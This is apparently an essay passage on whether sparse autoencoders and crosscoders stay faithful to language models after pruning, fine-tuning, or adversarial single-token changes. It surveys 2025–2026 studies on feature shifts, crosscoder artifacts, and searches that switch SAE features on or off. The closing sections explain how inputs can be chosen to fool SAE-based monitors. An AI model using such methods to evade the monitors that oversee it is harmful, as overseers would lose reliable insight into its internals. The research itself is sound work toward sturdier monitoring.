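Pruning can change the weights in measured steps. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google's published SAEs to pruned versions of two Gemma models. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also factors in the usual size of each weight's inputs. The table includes perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 64 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

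| Weights removed | Gemma 3 1B, FVU | Gemma 3 1B, perplexity | Gemma 2 2B, FVU | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 64 | 0.267 | 410 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 822 | 0.283 | 489 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 | 0.373 | 904 |
| 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 333 | 0.369 | 2,359 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1 million | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that the SAEs remain usable after Wanda has removed half the weights, but by then Gemma 3 can barely predict text. FVU also ranks the damage incorrectly with 30% of the weights removed, where Wanda gives the lower FVU but the higher perplexity. This may be because a few extreme values dominate the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in other models.

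The rise in FVU could mean that the old SAE fits less well, or that pruned activations are harder for any SAE to reconstruct. Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each pruned network, which helps to distinguish these explanations. For Gemma 2 with half its weights removed by Wanda, the new SAEs had an FVU of 0.379, versus 0.409 for SAEs trained on the unpruned network. These SAEs had a different design and rescaled the activations, so only the direction of the change is comparable. The drop suggests that the pruned activations were slightly easier to reconstruct and that the old SAE no longer fit them well.

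*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared an old SAE, trained on the original model, with a new one trained on the pruned model, using the same model, layer and amount of Wanda pruning. In the residual stream, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider for the MLP's output, at 63.1% against 75.0%. But in the residual stream the old SAE damaged the network's predictions less, raising cross-entropy by 0.11 instead of 0.17. It was also better at changing one attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate through the MLP without disturbing others. The new SAE may have been worse, so its results aren't a reliable upper limit on how well an SAE could do.

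Borobia and colleagues claim that rarely active features survive pruning far better than common ones. They trained one SAE before pruning and one after, and counted a feature as surviving if each SAE's version was the other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But both SAEs seem to have started from the same random seed. Training adjusts rarely active features less often, so they may match because they stayed close to their shared starting point. Comparing SAEs with different seeds would test this, although fewer than 4% of features matched across seeds even when the SAEs were trained on the same network.

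### Fine-tuning seen through a frozen SAE

Some researchers deliberately keep the old SAE to measure what fine-tuning changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including logical inference and refusing harmful requests. After training on inference, activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to their original values, but the similarity for the SAE's feature strengths was only 0.557. Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changed substantially even though the activations themselves stayed similar.

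The conclusion depends on Chopra's stated assumption that, because the SAE is frozen, "any change in latent outputs after fine-tuning reflects a genuine representational shift". A changed reading from a frozen SAE proves that the activation changed, but not that the network now uses the concept in the feature's label differently, since the label may no longer describe what the feature detects.

Activation similarity and feature similarity also measure different things. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. But if an SAE subtracts (10, 0) before encoding, and has one feature pointing up and one pointing down, the feature strengths for these activations have a similarity of 0. A feature with a threshold can also drop from 1.05 to zero when its input falls by 0.1. For comparison, Chopra could have measured how far feature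 similarity falls after a random change of the same size, but does not report this or the SAE's reconstruction error after training.

Chopra's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers relies on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis picks ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity of feature strengths fell further at layer 22 (to 0.71) than at layer 7 (to 0.90).

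Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, similarly assume that a feature usually keeps its meaning through fine-tuning, but they test some of the consequences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems and ranked the SAE's features by how much their strengths changed. Accuracy on other mathematics problems fell rapidly when they set the top features to zero, but not when they zeroed random features. A fairer comparison would zero features that are as active as the top ones but changed little, because many random features are probably inactive on these problems.

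In their second test, Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt instead of changing the weights. This changed many of the same features as fine-tuning did, including 57 of the 100 that changed most. The overlap suggests that fine-tuning moved activations in directions the original network already used, which the old SAE is more likely to fit. A score based on these features correlated above 0.75 with how much fine-tuning changed accuracy in different subjects. However, they selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to exaggerate a correlation.

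A frozen SAE can be useful even if its labels are wrong. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes an SAE with 256 features, trained only on the base model. Statistical models then use 100 to 160 saved checkpoints to learn how changes in these features relate to misaligned behaviour. The features must change consistently with behaviour, but nobody has to know what they mean. The predictions could still fail for a kind of fine-tuning that the checkpoints don't include.

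### Separating a changed network from a poor fit

Suppose a network represents French text by the activation (10, 0), and its logit for a French word is 0.3 times the strength of this signal. An SAE has one feature, pointing along the first coordinate. The table shows three ways fine-tuning might change the network.

| Change to the network | Activation | Old SAE's reading | Squared error | New SAE's reading | Fall in logit after ablating the old feature |
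|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Weaker signal | (8.66, 0) | 8.66 | 0 | 8.66 | 2.6 |
| Signal rotated by 30 degrees, later layers adjusted to match | (8.66, 5) | 8.66 | 25 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Later layers ignore the signal | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The old SAE gives the same reading whether the signal is weakened or rotated, even though rotation doesn't change the signal's strength. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by measuring reconstruction error or training a new SAE, but they have to ablate the feature to detect that later layers have stopped using the signal. Ablation also reveals the rotation, because the old surrogate predicts a fall of 2.6 and the actual fall is 2.25.

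In real networks, each of these checks has weaknesses. Low reconstruction error is poor evidence that features kept their meaning, because an SAE may achieve it without meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from random starting values. Replacing the network's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions damaged its predictions about as much as using reconstructions from fully trained SAEs.

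A new SAE trained from scratch may differ from the old one just because it started from different random weights. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, avoid this by continuing to train the old SAE on the new activations, so that each feature keeps its index. They studied a version of Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer questions about images. Their updated SAEs had an average FVU of 0.032, compared with 0.050 for SAEs given the same training from random weights. When they updated the SAEs on text tokens alone, the features stayed close to their old directions, but with image tokens, many features in the early layers rotated strongly.

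Image tokens are also a new kind of input, so this rotation doesn't measure the effect of the weight change alone. A good control would be to also continue training the old SAE on the original network, using the same new inputs. Any difference between the two updated SAEs beyond ordinary variation between training runs would come from the change in weights.

Accuracy on a task can't replace these checks because, as with the house prices, a classifier can beat the network while matching it less closely. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to recognise AI-written text. On one unfamiliar test set, the detector had an AUROC of 0.86. A classifier built from SAEs updated to fit the detector scored 0.83, while one built from the original model and its original SAEs scored 0.94.

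### Fitting both networks at once

A crosscoder is an SAE fitted to two networks together. Each feature has one strength for both networks but a separate direction in each:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

The original version, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty of

λ · Σ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If a feature's direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers therefore appeared to have a list of the concepts that fine-tuning had added.

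Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the penalty can put a shared concept on this list. They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose that a feature has strength 1, and that its true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model. For a true length r, the crosscoder minimises

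(r − length)² + λ · length

so the best length is r − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat direction shrinks to 0.6 and the base direction disappears. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is 35% as strong in the base model.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in the same direction.

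To detect both problems, they measure how much of a feature's chat direction is present in each model's activations and divide the base model's figure by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.35, not the zero implied by the crosscoder. A more detailed version of this test showed that most of the 3,176 features that the original method assigned only to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were not specific to it. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided the problem. Under that limit, two separate features use up two places, so training favours one shared feature.

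Minder and colleagues also tested the features causally. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and compared the output with the chat model's normal output. With the improved crosscoder, adding the half of the selected features that seemed most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of a response, while adding the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking the features by how specific they seemed to chat didn't identify the more important half.

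Even so, over full responses the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its features did. Crosscoders also give each feature a single strength for both models, so they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different text. This makes them poorly suited to testing Galichin and colleagues' explanation.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found that on artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders learned the concepts shared by both networks before those exclusive to one. Reserving some features for each network recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two networks with different designs and reports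 that some features classed as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two. The classification uses only the lengths of the feature vectors, so it can't detect this.

### When fine-tuning resembles the Lucas critique

Lucas's argument hardly applies to pruning without further training, because nothing re-optimises. Such pruning is closer to Haavelmo's example of removing a part from a car. Fine-tuning does re-optimise the network. If Galichin and colleagues are right, a surrogate's feature directions may survive fine-tuning, like the technology in the hiring example, even though its predictions of when the features activate do not.

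Whether an old surrogate still describes a model after further training probably depends on the type of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, mainly teaches it when to use mechanisms it already has. Steering base models on about 5–12% of tokens recovered most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate a stronger one's reasoning seems to add new mechanisms, which an old surrogate is less likely to describe.

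Even when old mechanisms survive training, its effects can be hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, they were much less successful at using worked solutions in the prompt to identify which features would change. Their score predicted the changes in accuracy well only after they identified those features from the trained network.

In all these experiments, the training objective did not include the surrogate, so any loss of fit was a side effect. Training that rewards a network based on the surrogate's output is closest to Lucas's case, because the network can learn to get a good output from the surrogate without the behaviour that this output used to indicate.

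## Inputs chosen to break the match

Even if nobody retrains a network, someone can choose inputs for which the surrogate's output differs from the network's. Average fidelity is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose the outputs differ on one prompt in a million. A test on 10,000 random prompts would then find no mismatch 99% of the time. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million variants that differ from it by a single token. If mismatches are as common among these variants, someone who needs only one mismatch can expect to find about two.

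### A reading that flips at a threshold

Many SAEs set a feature to zero unless its signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a feature labelled "medicine" has a threshold of 2, and that the network answers "yes" or "no" with a logit for "yes" of half the signal. Two nearly identical inputs might give these results:

| Signal | Feature's reading | Network's probability of "yes" | Predicted fall in logit if the signal is removed | Actual fall |
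|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 0 | 72.9% | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2.02 | 2.02 | 73.3% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The network treats the two inputs almost identically, but "medicine" appears in only one of the readings. For the first input, the surrogate wrongly predicts that removing the signal would have no effect. If signals just below the threshold are rare in ordinary text, this error hardly affects the average.

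In a TopK SAE, a feature can also disappear because another feature has become stronger. With k = 2 and strengths of 5, 3.01 and 3.00, raising the weakest by 0.02 pushes out the second feature, even though its own strength hasn't changed.

### Changing one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes that alter which features an SAE activates. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on chatbot requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and recorded which features were active at the end.

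Two texts were compared by the share of their k most active features that they had in common. Some searches were meant only to change the readings, and others to make them resemble the readings for an unrelated text, which initially shared less than 30% of these features with the original (35% for the smallest model). The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests. The other models and texts gave similar patterns.

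| Aim of the search | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the whole list of features | Overlap with the original fell to 20–30% |
| Match the list for an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
| Switch off a chosen feature | About 90% success |
| Switch on a feature that is active on the unrelated text | Over 60% success |
| Switch on one of the least active features | Consistent failure |

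Li and colleagues suspect that many of the least active features can't respond to any input. The other figures understate the worst case because they average over searches at every position in the text, while someone running the search could choose the position where it works best.

Li and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are at fault, because the changes to the text did not notably alter the network's own activations. They base this on probes that use the activations to detect a broad property, such as whether a headline is about business. On the altered texts, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points in 11 of 12 cases.

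This is good evidence that the activations still carried the general subject of each text. It is weaker evidence that they barely moved, since an activation can change a lot without crossing one probe's decision boundary. The searches also targeted the SAE, so the result doesn't show that a probe would be robust to a search that targeted it.

Some of the examples suggest that the activations did change. On one film review, a feature fell from 16th place to 11,918th. The encoder is linear up to its threshold, so the activation probably moved well away from the feature's direction, unlike in the "medicine" example. In another, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. A faithful surrogate might also show an increase, because "defenses" is a sporting term. Measuring how far each activation moved,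 and ablating the affected features on both versions of the text, would show how much of the change comes from the SAE.

### Earlier findings on saliency maps

Researchers had the same disagreement about saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's score. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made barely visible changes to 512 photographs. The network's labels stayed the same, but the maps changed substantially. Even random noise left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, and changes found by a search altered the maps far more.

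Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the problem to the network rather than the maps. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two pixel values. At (1.00, 0.99), only the first pixel affects the output, and at (0.99, 1.00), only the second does. The map moves entirely from one pixel to the other even though the output is 1 both times, and both maps are correct. In the "medicine" example, by contrast, the network's behaviour hardly changed and the reading was wrong.

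Later work explains more of this fragility. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes can jump at the boundary between two pieces even though its output doesn't. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks whose classifications are harder to change have more interpretable maps, which supports the view that part of the problem lies in the network. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in newer, CLIP-based models, where small image changes redirect the explanation maps without changing the predictions.

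Other failures come from the explanation method. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple surrogate to the model's outputs on altered versions of one input. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data but behave differently on these unnatural altered inputs, so that LIME's explanations look harmless.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that explanations should be robust to small changes in the input, so that a simplified model can replace the complex one near that input. The two-pixel network shows that this is too strict as a general rule, because a faithful surrogate has to change where the network's own dependence on its inputs changes abruptly.

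### Ordinary rewording

Some papers also use "adversarial" for difficult natural prompts, such as those in HaluEval, which were not chosen to make a particular surrogate fail. Failures on natural prompts are therefore better evidence about ordinary use than failures on inputs chosen to break the match.

Li and colleagues also tried 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. These versions kept between 66% and 73% of the original's most active features, so ordinary rewording changed the list considerably. But the synonym replacements never switched a chosen feature on or off, whereas searches could switch off about 90% of chosen features. The features chosen for switching off were the most active ones, which are usually far from the cut-off.

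Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the effect of the cut-off directly, using paraphrases and TopK SAEs for GPT-2. After paraphrasing, features closest to the cut-off disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. One feature ranked 128th, the last place above the cut-off, by a margin of only 0.022. It fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

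When k was raised from 32 to 128, the share of rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over SAEs of three sizes. The largest SAE's reconstruction error also fell, from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing k by average reconstruction would have meant picking the SAE with the least dependable rare features. Huang and colleagues measured survival on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, so the rates for single tokens may differ.

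A rare feature may correctly disappear after a paraphrase if it represents a particular word that the paraphrase removed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) addresses this by comparing changes in sets of active features with human judgements of how much the meaning changed, and finds a mismatch. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares six ordinary edits across 27 SAEs. On average, changing the surrounding context or format altered the readings more than changing punctuation or single words did, and this held for all 1,000 prompts tested.

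### Making encoders more stable

Huang and colleagues tried to stop features from disappearing by adding a penalty to the SAE's training:

λ · average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

The average is over the features active on the original text. Here aᵢ is feature i's score on the paraphrase, B is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cut-off, and γ is the lead over B that the feature should have. With γ = 0.5, a feature that leads by 0.2 has a penalty of 0.3 before weighting by λ, and one that leads by 2 has none. The table compares this penalty with other changes to training.

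| Training | Rare features surviving a paraphrase | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 0.880 |
| Encourage the same active features on both texts | 65.5% | 0.886 |
| Widen the gap at the cut-off | 42.8% | 3.584 |
| Keep active features ahead of their competitors | 70.7% | 0.888 |

Huang and colleagues chose the last method's settings using these paraphrases, so its result on new texts is more reliable. On new texts, the method raised survival from 46.7% to 55.5%, so nearly half of the rare features still disappeared. It helped little in other models, with a gain of 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

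*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) adds a penalty on the squares of the feature strengths. If two features point in almost the same direction, the usual penalty barely distinguishes strengths of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so a tiny change in the activation can move the whole signal from one feature to the other. The squares sum to 4, 4 and 2, so the added penalty favours sharing the signal and makes the split change gradually.

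Chaudhry and colleagues prove that this penalty limits how fast the ideal feature strengths can change with the activation. But the actual encoder only approximates the ideal strengths, and a small change can still switch off a weak feature. In an artificial test, the penalty slightly reduced explained variance. Chaudhry and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of features that never activate, and they did not test the SAEs against a worst-case search.

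Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replace tokens while training the sparse autoencoder so that it relies less on concepts that usually occur together. They report better probing results and a smaller loss of performance off-distribution. These results concern robustness to unfamiliar text, which doesn't imply robustness to inputs found by searching for failures.

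### Limits on the worst case

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) therefore calculate both a lower and an upper bound on the worst mismatch between a surrogate and its network. They record the network's activations on several paraphrases of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains them. They then search the box for a mismatch, and the worst one must be at least as large as the one they find. A verifier, a program that calculates limits over a whole region at once, proves an upper bound on the mismatch anywhere in the box.

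Ladner and Althoff also retrained an SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty based on these limits. This lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but the typical limit was still about 50 in a single coordinate. In a typical box, no coordinate is more than 0.69 from its middle value, so the guarantee is very loose compared with the effect of paraphrasing.

Retraining worsened the typical limit close to the original sentence, from 11 to 30 in boxes that extended only 0.01 in each direction, but improved it from 320 to 95 in boxes ten times as wide. The retrained SAE also had fewer active features, an average of 14 instead of 74. In the paraphrase boxes, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the network, whose most likely next token changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single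 word.

The worst point in a box may not correspond to any sentence because, as with patched coordinates, values that each occur naturally may never occur together. For example, Ladner and Althoff replaced "someone" with "somebody" in a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample. They report that biology-related features disappeared from the eight most active at a point that a search had found near the two sentences' activations, not on the reworded sentence itself.

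### How often failures occur in use

The success rate of a search is the share of attempts that found a failure. It doesn't measure how often people will send such inputs by chance. To estimate that, a developer can check a random sample of real prompts. If the surrogate misreads none of 10,000, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In a service that handles a million prompts a day, the surrogate could still misread up to 300 of them.

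This estimate no longer applies if users start looking for failures. Keeping a model private offers only partial protection, because Li and colleagues found that inputs optimised for one model also changed SAE readings in other models, though less. If hostile users want to evade a monitor, one reusable failure may therefore matter more than a low error rate on ordinary prompts.
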